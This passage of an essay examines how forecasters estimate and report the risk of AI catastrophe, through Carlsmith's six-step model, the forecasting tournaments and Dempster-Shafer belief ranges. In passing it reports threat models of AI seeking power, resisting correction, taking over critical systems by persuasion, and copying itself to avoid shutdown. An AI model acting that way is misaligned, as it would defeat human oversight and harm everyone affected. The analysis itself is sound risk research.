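Most animals that died out could not foresee the danger or discuss how to respond. The narrower class of species that met a more intelligent one fits the worry about AI better. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) considers an argument of this kind based on chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on humans. He calls it suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but the fate of mice never depended on them. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can control much of how they build AI, though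 perhaps not enough.

The Industrial Revolution shows how thoroughly a technology can change the way people live, but it is a limited reference class for AI catastrophe because its machines could not plan. Past accidents have the same limitation. Carlsmith points out that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread, whereas he is worried about systems that would actively resist correction.

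These cases are still some evidence, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that past breakthroughs and disasters can offer qualitative insight. The slow pace of most historical change is a reason to lower an estimate, and the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived is a reason to raise it. The historical record doesn't show how much weight to give each, so a forecaster who starts from the first could easily end up below 1%, while one who starts from the second could end up above 10%.

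### A model with six steps

When past cases are no help, a forecaster can try to calculate the probability from a model. Narayanan and Kapoor take their example of a perfect model from a Sherlock Holmes story. Before a stakeout, Holmes says the chance of catching his suspect is exactly two-thirds. He can be this precise because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a jewel hidden in one of them, and because everything else the man does is predictable.

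Researchers have also tried to build models for AI. Several have estimated how much computation human-level AI would need by assuming it needs about as much as a human brain, then making further assumptions about the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider these assumptions far weaker than those behind the asteroid estimate. Such models also leave out whether people would lose control of the AI.

Carlsmith wrote his model, which includes loss of control, in 2021 at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. The model divides one route to existential catastrophe into six steps, all of which would have to happen by 2070. By existential catastrophe he means, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically have. He gives each step a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened. The last two columns of the table show the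 effect of moving each probability by 15 percentage points, with a cap of 100%.

| Step | Carlsmith's figure | 15 points lower | 15 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans and understands what power would get it | 65% | 50% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 65% | 95% |
| AI that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that will but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 25% | 55% |
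| Some AI systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 50% | 80% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 25% | 55% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 80% | 100% |
| **All six** | **5.1%** | **0.8%** | **18.4%** |

All six inputs to Carlsmith's estimate are judgements. He based the 65% on his own forecast of AI progress, which drew on research at Open Philanthropy and on expert opinion. He found the third step especially hard to think about, and admitted that he hadn't thought much about the sixth. Scientists can check the inputs to the asteroid estimate against impact records and test data, but they have no comparable data for any of Carlsmith's steps.

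An error of 15 percentage points is not large for questions like these, since few people could explain why the chance of strong incentives should be 80% rather than 65%. If all six figures are off by that much in the same direction, the result could be as low as 0.8% or as high as 18.4%, a 23-fold difference.

Suppose that each of the six figures is equally likely to be 15 points too high or too low, independently of the others. The errors all go in the same direction in only two of the 64 possible combinations, and just over half of the combinations give a result between 2.3% and 6.3%. In practice the errors are probably related. Someone who underestimates how hard it is to control an AI system's aims may also underestimate how often such systems will cause damage once in use. That would make the extremes more likely than two in 64.

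The calculation shows how sensitive the final figure is to its inputs. It doesn't show that 0.8–18.4% is the right range for anyone's credence, because the choice of 15 points was arbitrary. Carlsmith did a similar test with his own low and high figures for the steps and got results from about 1% to 40%.

The way Carlsmith divided the argument can also affect his estimate. People may be reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so adding steps tends to lower the result. Using very few steps can raise it by hiding how many separate things have to go wrong. Carlsmith recast the argument in three steps and again got about 5%, but this is weak confirmation, since by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

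He also regards 5% as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, because such a catastrophe could happen even if some of the six steps did not. For example, people might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases, but calls this adjustment "especially unprincipled".

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. Greater confidence that powerful AI is coming can't explain the whole increase. Even with the first step at 100%, the other five figures multiply to 7.9%, and adding two points for other scenarios keeps the total just under 10%. He must also have become more pessimistic about a later step in the argument or about the scenarios outside it.

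Carlsmith breaks his 5% estimate into steps, which is useful because a critic can say which step she rejects and substitute her own probability. He gave this as one of his reasons for using numbers, and asked readers to hold them "very lightly". But nobody has a theory that determines the probability of each step, so his estimate rests on judgement as much as one given without any working does.

### The 2022 tournament

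Narayanan and Kapoor call the third kind of estimate "feelings dressed up as numbers". In their view, a forecaster who relies on judgement still needs past cases or a theory to base it on; she just doesn't explain how she used them. They accept that explaining can be hard, since people often can't put their intuitions into words.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament may be the most elaborate attempt to collect judgements about AI catastrophe risk. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 169 participants. Some were superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts. Others were experts in AI, nuclear war, pandemics and related fields. Participants estimated the risk of human extinction from several causes and answered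 dozens of shorter-term questions.

The participants worked in teams and competed for money. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the plan as combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction, so that the two groups would converge on good forecasts.

The organisers knew that rewarding accuracy would be difficult. A few months earlier, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), two of whom later co-authored the tournament's results, had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on such forecasts arrives slowly and that good proxies for distant outcomes are hard to find. Forecasts about extinction by 2100 cannot be scored in time to reward the people who made them. The tournament instead offered bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive arguments and accurately predicted each other's forecasts, as *Announcing “Forecasting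 Existential Risks”* explains.

These were the estimates of the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The AI experts' median estimate was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' median. The AI experts disagreed even more among themselves. A quarter of them gave 12% or more and another quarter gave 0.25% or less, at least a 48-fold difference. Reporting only that "AI experts put the risk at 3%" leaves out this disagreement.

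Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. The tournament's format may partly explain this. In comments under the announcement, one participant recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten their reasoning. Another doubted that people could work through such complicated subjects in writing while replying at different times. A third commenter wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn.

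The medians may also have depended on who took part and who dropped out. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI risk is common in that movement. About half of the experts and about a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out. One commenter suspected that the experts who took part were unusually open to strange ideas, including the idea that AI might kill everyone.

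Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at the reasons forecasters gave. Some imagined AI taking over critical systems by persuading the people who run them. Others imagined it accidentally wiping out humanity by cooling the planet, because computers run faster at low temperatures. Some were less worried because AI might look for resources in space instead. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing wrong with such speculation, but they don't think it makes the forecasters' hunches more credible than anyone else's.

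In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the organisers (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggest a different explanation for the stalemate. They write that it would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as Bayes' rule requires, but less so if they had limited reasoning ability and looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on distant questions where they ran little risk of embarrassment. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, and overestimated how high other participants' long-term forecasts would be.

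If this is right, the disagreement may reflect the forecasters' biases more than the state of the evidence. But such biases can affect forecasts more when the evidence is weak. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that if election forecasters consistently favoured incumbents, the bias would show after a few elections. Forecasts of extinction in 2100 cannot be checked this way.

More recent forecasts fit this explanation. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked its 2026 panel about a much smaller AI-driven disaster by 2050, the superforecasters' median was 70%, above the experts' 62%, so superforecasters are not just less worried about AI in general. Both groups most often mentioned cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure as causes, and these have closer precedents than extinction does. The comparison is only suggestive, because two probabilities above 50% cannot differ by more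 than a factor of two, whereas estimates of a small risk can differ a thousandfold.

### Eight weeks of argument

Scott Alexander suggested that many tournament participants had hardly come across the arguments about AI extinction, and had too little time to absorb them while considering a dozen other questions. The institute's next project gave participants more time and only one subject to consider.

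*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project in April and May 2023 that brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The concerned participants were experts recommended by Open Philanthropy staff and others in the effective altruism community. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, discussed it online and on video calls, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

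Everyone estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined this as human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, either the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million. This definition is narrower than Carlsmith's, which includes a future in which billions of people survive but are disempowered.

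The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, so published accounts of the study quote different pairs of numbers. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives the starting medians, which differ by a factor of 250. The study's abstract gives the final medians, which differ by a factor of about 170. The brief also describes the event as extinction at one point, although the question included permanent collapse.

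Even the concerned group's small drop was partly due to outside events. Three of the six members who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence that the groups had engaged with and understood each other. Participants could summarise the other side's arguments well, both during the project and in later surveys. The groups also largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI would surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

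The concerned group and the sceptics disagreed about how soon AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Their estimates of the risk over the next thousand years were much closer. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, to at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or a severe fall in human well-being.

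No event expected by 2030 looked likely to settle the dispute. One of the most promising questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical concerned participant's estimate and a typical sceptic's from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

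Much of the remaining disagreement came from different starting points, in effect different reference classes. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, like Carlsmith's, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for forecasting.

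The collaboration therefore comes closer than the tournament to the case where, on Carr's looser account, evidence calls for a range. Informed people shared much the same evidence, understood each other's arguments and still ended up far apart. But the study was small, and the researchers had chosen the participants for their disagreement, so it can't show how common such disagreement is.

### Percentages and odds

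The tournament's organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates. When asked for percentages, the graduates gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100, and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

In a follow-up survey, the organisers asked people from the same sample to express the risk as a 1-in-X chance, after showing them examples of known odds. These included a coin toss (1 in 2), dying from a lightning strike (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). The median for extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million.

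Both the answer format and the examples changed between the surveys, so it isn't clear which caused the drop. People often use percentages for things like election results, where numbers between 5% and 95% are normal, and they associate odds with lotteries. But the examples of very rare events could also have lowered the answers. A commenter on the tournament's announcement proposed separating the two effects by having one group answer in percentages after seeing rare events and another answer in odds after seeing common ones.

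Most of these people probably had no settled credence of 5%, or of 1 in 15 million, before anyone asked. They seem to have worked out a number on the spot, heavily influenced by the question. A precise figure from a public survey about extinction may therefore reflect the questionnaire more than the public's beliefs.

A member of the institute's staff, commenting in a personal capacity, expected odds to have a weaker effect on experts and superforecasters, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The commenter who had raised the issue agreed, but replied that the public's estimates had fallen so far that a much weaker effect could still matter. For example, even a 100-fold reduction would lower the AI experts' median from 3% to 0.03%.

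### Disagreement between people and doubt within one

Experts' estimates can vary widely even when nobody's credence is imprecise, although Narayanan and Kapoor treat the huge variation between estimates of AI risk as a sign that forecasters are making numbers up. Suppose one doctor thinks a patient has a 5% chance of cancer and another, who has seen the scan, thinks it is 80%. Each may have the credence that her evidence supports. Even if both have seen the scan, one may have misread it.

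Agreement among forecasters would not show that the evidence was precise either. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that future forecasters will start from the tournament's published medians and adjust them only slightly. That would bring their estimates closer together even if nobody had learned anything new about AI.

The statistics published with such estimates are easily misread. One reader of the tournament's announcement remarked that the 95% confidence intervals for extinction risk looked quite narrow, with upper ends only two to five times the lower ends. Another replied that the intervals describe uncertainty about each group's median, not how unsure any individual forecaster was.

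Two groups can give very different probabilities and still partly agree about the evidence. Lohn shows that the sceptics and the concerned group could, mathematically, see equally strong evidence that a catastrophe will happen and still give probabilities 250 times apart. They would differ only in how much evidence they saw against it and how much they thought they didn't know. He doesn't think this happened, because the groups gave different reasons, but their probabilities alone can't rule it out.

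A person who learns about a disagreement may still have to take it into account. Imagine someone who has followed all eight weeks of argument, considers both groups equally careful and can't find the mistake in either side's case. If she takes the average of the final medians, 20% and 0.12%, she gets about 10%. Another method is logarithmic pooling, which Lohn describes as suitable for combining the views of experts who have assessed the same evidence. With two experts and equal weights, it amounts to taking the geometric mean of their odds. Here the odds are 0.25 and about 0.0012, so the result is

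√(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.017,

or a probability of about 1.7%.

Her answer changes sixfold depending on the method, and she has learned nothing about AI that would help her choose one. This gives her a reason to have an imprecise credence, but only if she trusts both groups equally. A participant who thinks the other side is using the wrong reference class has no such reason, and the groups' failure to converge suggests that many participants thought this.

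Variation in one person's estimates is better evidence of imprecision than disagreement between people, because differences in information, background or team loyalty can't explain it. Carlsmith reports in a footnote that his central estimate varied from about 1% to about 10%, depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. Leike said much the same about his own p(doom). If the evidence clearly favoured 5%, Carlsmith had studied it closely enough that his estimate should not have varied this much.

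However, changes of mood are a human weakness, and Joyce's argument is about what even a perfect reasoner could conclude from the evidence. Carlsmith might have had a sharp credence that he could not reliably identify. He could also have got a more stable number by averaging his answers over many days.

His test with low-end and high-end inputs is more relevant, because it doesn't depend on how he felt on a given day. Even after writing a long report, he thought a range of inputs was worth trying, and they gave results from about 1% to about 40%. If further thought about the same evidence would not have narrowed that range of inputs, an imprecise credence would describe his position better than 5% did, but readers can't tell from the footnote whether it would have.

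His later increase to more than 10% doesn't settle the question either. The new figure was above the range his estimates covered as his mood changed, but it could fit within the wider range from his test, which is what we would expect if the evidence had left that wider range open. But a sharp credence of 5% that new evidence could easily shift could have moved just as far in a year. To distinguish these two explanations, researchers could ask forecasters for low and high inputs, give them several weeks to think without new information, and see whether the ranges narrowed.

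## Reporting a range instead

A forecaster who thinks one number would mislead can publish a range. Carlsmith reported two ranges. His central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and his model's estimate ranged from about 1% to 40% as he changed its inputs. Readers should draw different conclusions from these ranges, even though they look similar in print.

### Four meanings of "1% to 20%"

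Suppose a forecaster publishes "1% to 20%" as her estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe this century. To find out what she means, we could ask whether she thinks the catastrophe is more likely than drawing the one black ball from a bag of twenty, a 5% chance.

If her range is an imprecise credence, she can't say whether the catastrophe is more or less likely than an event with a 5% chance, because her evidence doesn't favour any number between 1% and 20% over the others. She does consider it less likely than drawing the one black ball from a bag of four (25%), and more likely than drawing it from a bag of 200 (0.5%).

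Alternatively, she may have a sharp credence and use the range to forecast where it would settle after another year of evidence and argument. The range then describes how resilient her credence is, and she can answer the question about the bag today. Her present credence must equal the average of the credences she might end up with, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. (If she expected her estimate to rise on average, she would already have a reason to raise it.) For simplicity, suppose she is sure it will settle at either 1% or 20%. If she thinks these are equally likely, her credence now is 10.5%, well above the 5% for the black ball. If she thinks 1% is four times as likely as 20%, her credence is 4.8%, just below it.

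Her present credence could even lie outside the range. She may be only 90% sure that her estimate will settle between 1% and 20%, with a 5% chance of it ending up higher and a 5% chance of it ending up lower. If it ends up higher, it could be close to 100%, so her credence today could be as high as 23%.

A forecast like this has to allow for changes of method as well as new evidence. *My P(doom) is 17.42%* reports an estimate that had risen over the previous year, mostly because the forecasting model changed. The old method started with the writer's own arguments, then reduced the result by more than a factor of ten. The writer now considers that adjustment "completely wrong". Someone who had predicted the new estimate by considering only what AI companies might release that year would probably have chosen too narrow a range.

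A range can also show what a model produces as its inputs vary, as Carlsmith's 1–40% did. Herrington's *We made a map of the doom debate* describes a 2026 project that lets readers enter their own probabilities into a tree of routes to AI disaster and see how sensitive their conclusions are to each assumption. If "1% to 20%" came from a model like this, the forecaster's answer about the bag would depend on which inputs she considers best. She may not take 20% seriously if reaching it requires the most pessimistic value for every input. The risk could also be higher than 20%, because the model may leave out some routes to catastrophe. The range is most useful for finding the inputs that most affect the result.

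Finally, "1% to 20%" may run from a group's lowest answer to its highest. Each member can then answer the question about the bag, but their answers conflict. The range doesn't show whether most of them are above 5% or only one is. It also depends on who was asked, since adding one more pessimist could raise the top to 70% without anyone learning anything about AI. More evidence might not narrow the range either, as the eight-week project with sceptics and concerned experts showed.

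### Classifying a real range

These meanings can be hard to tell apart. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a November 2026 forecast from the AI Futures Project, gives "a 35-65% chance" that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. The range concerns what AI will be able to do, not whether it will cause a catastrophe. Lifland and colleagues consider such AI very dangerous, but to get a p(doom) from their range, you would also have to estimate what the AI would do once it existed.

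The post has six authors, and the range most likely runs from the lowest of their individual forecasts to the highest. They write that "all of us" expect an earlier milestone, AI that could replace a company's human AI researchers, to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also keep separate forecasts. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Eli Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. If 35–65% is a spread of this kind, one author is at about 35% and another at about 65%, and both may have sharp credences.

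The other readings fit less well. The post compares several models, but they mainly estimate when AI will be able to replace human AI researchers, with central dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The post does not present 35–65% as the result of varying the models' inputs. The range also doesn't look like a forecast of where the authors' views will settle, since those views had just changed quickly. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance that AI would speed up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026 below 4%. They now estimate that this has happened, based on METR's assessment of Anthropic. After being this surprised, they should expect to be surprised again. An imprecise credence that all six share is harder to rule out, because "we predict a 35-65% chance" would be a natural way to express one.

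Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, quotes the range correctly but then sums it up as "they predict superintelligence in 2027". That is a poor summary of any of the four meanings, because a person at 35% thinks this AI probably won't arrive in time. But the forecast's subtitle, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", encouraged that summary. (An intelligence explosion is when AI rapidly improves AI.) One clause saying whose estimates lay at 35% and 65% would have made the range much more informative.

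### A die with three unseen sides

All four kinds of range consist of probabilities. Lohn proposes that analysts also describe the evidence, using Dempster-Shafer theory. He gives the example of someone who has seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, and wants to know whether the next roll will show a star.

She knows that one of the six sides has a star, so her evidence supports a star to degree 1/6, or about 17%. In Dempster-Shafer theory this is the Belief in a star. She also knows that two sides are blank, so her evidence supports no star to degree 2/6. Subtracting this from 1 leaves 4/6, or about 67%, which is the Plausibility of a star. The gap of 3/6 between Belief and Plausibility comes from the three sides she hasn't seen. If she had seen all six, Belief and Plausibility would both equal the probability of a star.

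To give a single probability, she has to assume something about the unseen sides. Lohn suggests 1/3, because one of the three sides she has seen has a star. This assumes the unseen sides resemble the ones she has seen. If she instead gives each unseen side a 50% chance of having a star, she gets 1/6 + (3/6 × 1/2) = 5/12, or about 42%. She can't tell from what she knows about the die which assumption is right.

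Lohn distinguishes randomness (which side comes up) from ignorance (what is on the sides), and thinks ignorance is by far the larger problem in AI risk. He mentions a study in which AI models recommended using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. That result may measure well how the models behave in the simulation, but experts still don't know how real crises will develop or how much people will defer to an AI's advice.

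Belief also differs from probability in how it treats unreliable sources, which Lohn illustrates with characters from the board game Cluedo. Mrs Peacock, a witness who is 80% reliable, says that Colonel Mustard is the killer. This gives a juror 80% Belief in his guilt, but not 20% Belief in his innocence, because if Mrs Peacock is unreliable, her testimony is worthless and Mustard might still be guilty. The remaining 20% is ignorance, and the Plausibility of his guilt is 100%.

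### What "25%" leaves out

Lohn would record an expert's view of AI catastrophe as three numbers that add up to 1: support for catastrophe (C), support for no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I). Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I. For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

He converts a triplet to a probability by ignoring the ignorance and calculating what share of the remaining support is for catastrophe:

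p = C / (C + N).

The concerned group's starting median of 25% in the eight-week project could come from very different triplets. An expert who gives [0.25, 0.75, 0] thinks she has all the relevant evidence and that three-quarters of it points away from catastrophe. Another who thinks she has almost none of the evidence might give [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. The formula gives 25% for both, since 0.001 / 0.004 = 0.25, but the Plausibility of catastrophe is 25% for the first expert and 99.7% for the second. Lohn is right that a policymaker would want to know which expert an estimate came from.

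But the formula also has a problem. It gives 25% for the expert who has almost no evidence, based only on a 3-to-1 balance within 0.4% of the total. If she instead splits her ignorance evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe, she gets 0.001 + 0.498 = 0.499, or about 50%. This table compares the two methods. The expert in its last row has some evidence for catastrophe and none against it.

| Triplet [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | Probability by Lohn's formula | Probability with ignorance split evenly |
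|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die: [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 17% | 67% | 33% | 42% |
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% | 50% |
| [0.25, 0, 0.75] | 25% | 100% | 100% | 62.5% |

Lohn suggests that an expert with the last triplet might say "25%" when she means her Belief rather than her probability. That seems plausible, but his formula would then put her probability of catastrophe at 100%, even though three-quarters of her triplet is ignorance. For an expert with no evidence, [0, 0, 1], the formula would require dividing zero by zero.

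An even split isn't clearly better, because it relies on the principle of indifference, which makes the result depend on how people list the possibilities. The triplets support Lohn's claim that a single probability hides the state of the evidence, but they also show that even a full description of the evidence may not determine a probability. Anyone who needs one must assume something about what the missing evidence would show, and for the expert at [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], that assumption almost entirely determines the probability.

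### Combining two experts

Lohn next considers two hypothetical experts, A and B, who are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will happen. To combine their views, an analyst has to decide what the remaining 85% and 80% mean.

Suppose they are evidence against catastrophe, so the triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Dempster's rule for combining independent sources starts by multiplying each part of A's view by each part of B's:

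| | B for catastrophe (0.2) | B against (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| **A for catastrophe (0.15)** | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| **A against (0.85)** | 0.17 | 0.68 |

The experts agree on catastrophe in the cell with 0.03 and on no catastrophe in the cell with 0.68. The other two cells, which total 0.29, are contradictory because they combine one expert's support for catastrophe with the other's support for its absence. Dempster's rule discards them and divides the remaining cells by their total, 0.71, so the Belief in catastrophe is 0.03 / 0.71, or about 4.2%. Because neither triplet includes any ignorance, the Plausibility is also 4.2%.

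Suppose instead that the remaining 85% and 80% are ignorance, so the triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. The four products are the same, but nothing conflicts, because an expert who doesn't know can't contradict one who has evidence. The cells with 0.12 and 0.17 now count towards catastrophe, so Belief is 0.03 + 0.12 + 0.17 = 0.32. The remaining 0.68 is ignorance, so Plausibility is 100%. The experts' stated confidence hasn't changed, but the combined Belief is almost eight times as high.

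A combined estimate of 4.2% may look odd when neither expert's estimate is below 15%. Lohn explains that if two people independently provide evidence against something, the case against it is stronger than either could make alone. But this assumes a neutral starting point of 50%, so that any estimate below 50% counts as evidence against catastrophe. Few people would consider 50% the obvious starting point for an event as unusual as AI catastrophe. Suppose everyone had started at 10% before A and B looked into the matter. Their estimates of 15% and 20% would then both be evidence for catastrophe, and combining them with Bayes' rule would give about 28%.

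The result also depends on how conflict between the experts is handled. Yager's rule, an alternative to Dempster's, counts the contradictory 0.29 as ignorance instead of discarding it. For the triplets without ignorance, this gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Yager's rule may suit AI better, since the experts may disagree because neither knows enough.

Lohn also works through a case between the extremes, in which the analyst considers both experts only 30% reliable. The analyst multiplies each expert's support for and against catastrophe by 0.3 and counts the rest as ignorance, which gives [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. The two rules then nearly agree, because hardly any of the support conflicts. Belief is about 8%, higher than either expert's discounted figure of 4.5% or 6%, and Plausibility is just under 60%.

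These rules all assume that the experts have independent evidence. AI researchers mostly read the same papers and test the same models, so an analyst who applied the rules to a dozen researchers' estimates would count much of the evidence repeatedly. Logarithmic pooling, which suits experts who share evidence, keeps the result close to the individual views.

| How the analyst treats the experts' 15% and 20% | Belief | Plausibility |
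|---|---|---|
| Remainder is evidence against, conflict discarded | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Remainder is evidence against, conflict counted as ignorance | 3% | 32% |
| Remainder is ignorance | 32% | 100% |
| Experts 30% reliable, independent evidence, conflict discarded | 7.8% | 58% |
| Experts 30% reliable, same evidence | 5.2% | 75% |

Lohn calls this variety of methods, and the strange results they sometimes give, "an important shortcoming". The best-known example comes from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. Two doctors each give a patient a 1% chance of having a brain tumour, but one is 99% sure of meningitis and the other is 99% sure of concussion. A tumour is the only diagnosis they both allow, so Dempster's rule discards the others and treats the tumour as certain, though both doctors consider it very unlikely.

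Lohn admits two further limits. Belief and Plausibility are not always lower and upper bounds on a probability, especially when an analyst has combined conflicting sources, so a reader should check how the analyst got "4% to 60%" before treating it as an imprecise credence. Experts asked for Belief and Plausibility would also be trying to "quantify the unknowable". They might do worse than with probabilities, which forecasters have practised much more, or better, if a source's reliability is easier to judge than its claims. There have been too few AI catastrophes to test this, and Lohn hopes that remains true. He says the main reason to use Belief and Plausibility is clearer communication, not accuracy.

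### Two more questions for experts

Most of Lohn's practical advice doesn't depend on these calculations. He wants policymakers to keep asking for the probability of an AI catastrophe, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

Lohn also offers another wording, "How certain are you that this risk will occur?" This seems worse, because most experts would probably hear it as a second request for their probability and repeat the number they already gave. He says that asking about the strength of the evidence is "even better".

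Another option is to ask the expert for her probability and "what fraction of the information needed" she has, which is enough to calculate the triplet. If she gives 25% and says she has a tenth of the information, her triplet is [0.025, 0.075, 0.9]. But nobody knows how much information a good estimate of AI catastrophe risk would need, so the tenth would be even harder to defend than the 25%.

The two questions about evidence would be useful even if experts answered in words. An expert who says "25%, with a few suggestive experiments on one side and hardly anything on the other" tells a minister more than one who says only "25%". The minister could also ask about each side separately, and might find that two experts with very different probabilities agree about the experiments. Lohn doesn't expect this approach to make experts sound more reassuring. Plausibility will be high where there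 is little evidence against catastrophe, and he thinks such alarming figures might lead to more aggressive policies.

### Where ranges go wrong

Anyone who publishes a range can be asked why it ends where it does. Philosophers raise this objection to imprecise credences, but how serious it is in practice depends on what the range means. If the range is the spread of a group's answers, its ends need little defence because they are the lowest and highest answers. If a forecaster is predicting where her estimate will settle, she can state the chance that it will fall outside the range, and readers can later check whether it did. If the range comes from a model, its ends are only as good as the inputs the author chose to try. The ends of an imprecise credence are the hardest to defend, so its author may do better to mark them as approximate by writing "roughly 1% to 20%".

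A range can also be too wide to be informative. Leike's 10–90% excludes LeCun's estimate of less than 0.01%, but it includes Kokotajlo's 70% and most values between the two. In Lohn's example, the range from Belief to Plausibility is 0.1–99.7%, which excludes almost nobody's estimate. A range this wide may describe the evidence accurately, but it does little to help an official choose between policies.

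Readers also turn ranges back into single numbers. Carlsmith's model gave about 5% with his preferred inputs and from about 1% to 40% with others. Someone who saw only that range and took its midpoint would get about 20%, four times his estimate. Most ranges for small risks have this problem because they tend to extend much further above the best estimate than below it.

### Experiments on how people read ranges

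Some readers take the top of a range as the true value. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a research review, describes an early study in which Johnson and Slovic told members of the American public about a hypothetical chemical in drinking water. The most likely estimate of the cancer risk was one in a million, but the true risk could be as low as zero or as high as ten in a million. About half of the respondents thought the highest number was the correct one. The sample wasn't representative of the public, so the proportion may be different for other readers.

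Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015), in *At Home on the Range?*, investigated which parts of a range people consider most likely. In the version that the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes, participants saw only a range and chose whether all values were equally likely, the middle values were more likely, or the extremes were more likely. Most chose one of the first two options, in fairly balanced proportions, and a small percentage chose the extremes. The answers were similar whether the range was for a quantity, such as a temperature, or for the probability of an event.

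The result for probabilities matters most here, because it suggests that readers would interpret a bare "1% to 20%" in different ways. Many would give the ends as much weight as the middle, which is very different from what someone reporting a model's range usually believes. A range can also express an imprecise credence, where the person giving it declines to say which values are more likely. None of the three interpretations offered in the experiment matches this, so it can't show how many readers would have understood a range that way.

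More numerate participants were more likely to favour the middle values. However, *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* reports that highly numerate participants gave more accurate estimates overall but were more prone to treat all values as about equally likely. Forecasters therefore can't count on a mathematically skilled audience to read a range as they intended.

Readers' views also influence how they interpret a range. In two studies reported in *Seeing What You Want to See*, Dieckmann's team found that people's motives and worldviews affected which values they considered most likely. Numeracy and reasoning ability did not explain the effect. The studies didn't concern AI, but published ranges for AI catastrophe seem especially open to this effect, since many readers already have strong opinions about the technology. Given a range of 1% to 20%, a campaigner for a pause could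 take 20% as the likely figure, while an AI company's lobbyist could take 1%.

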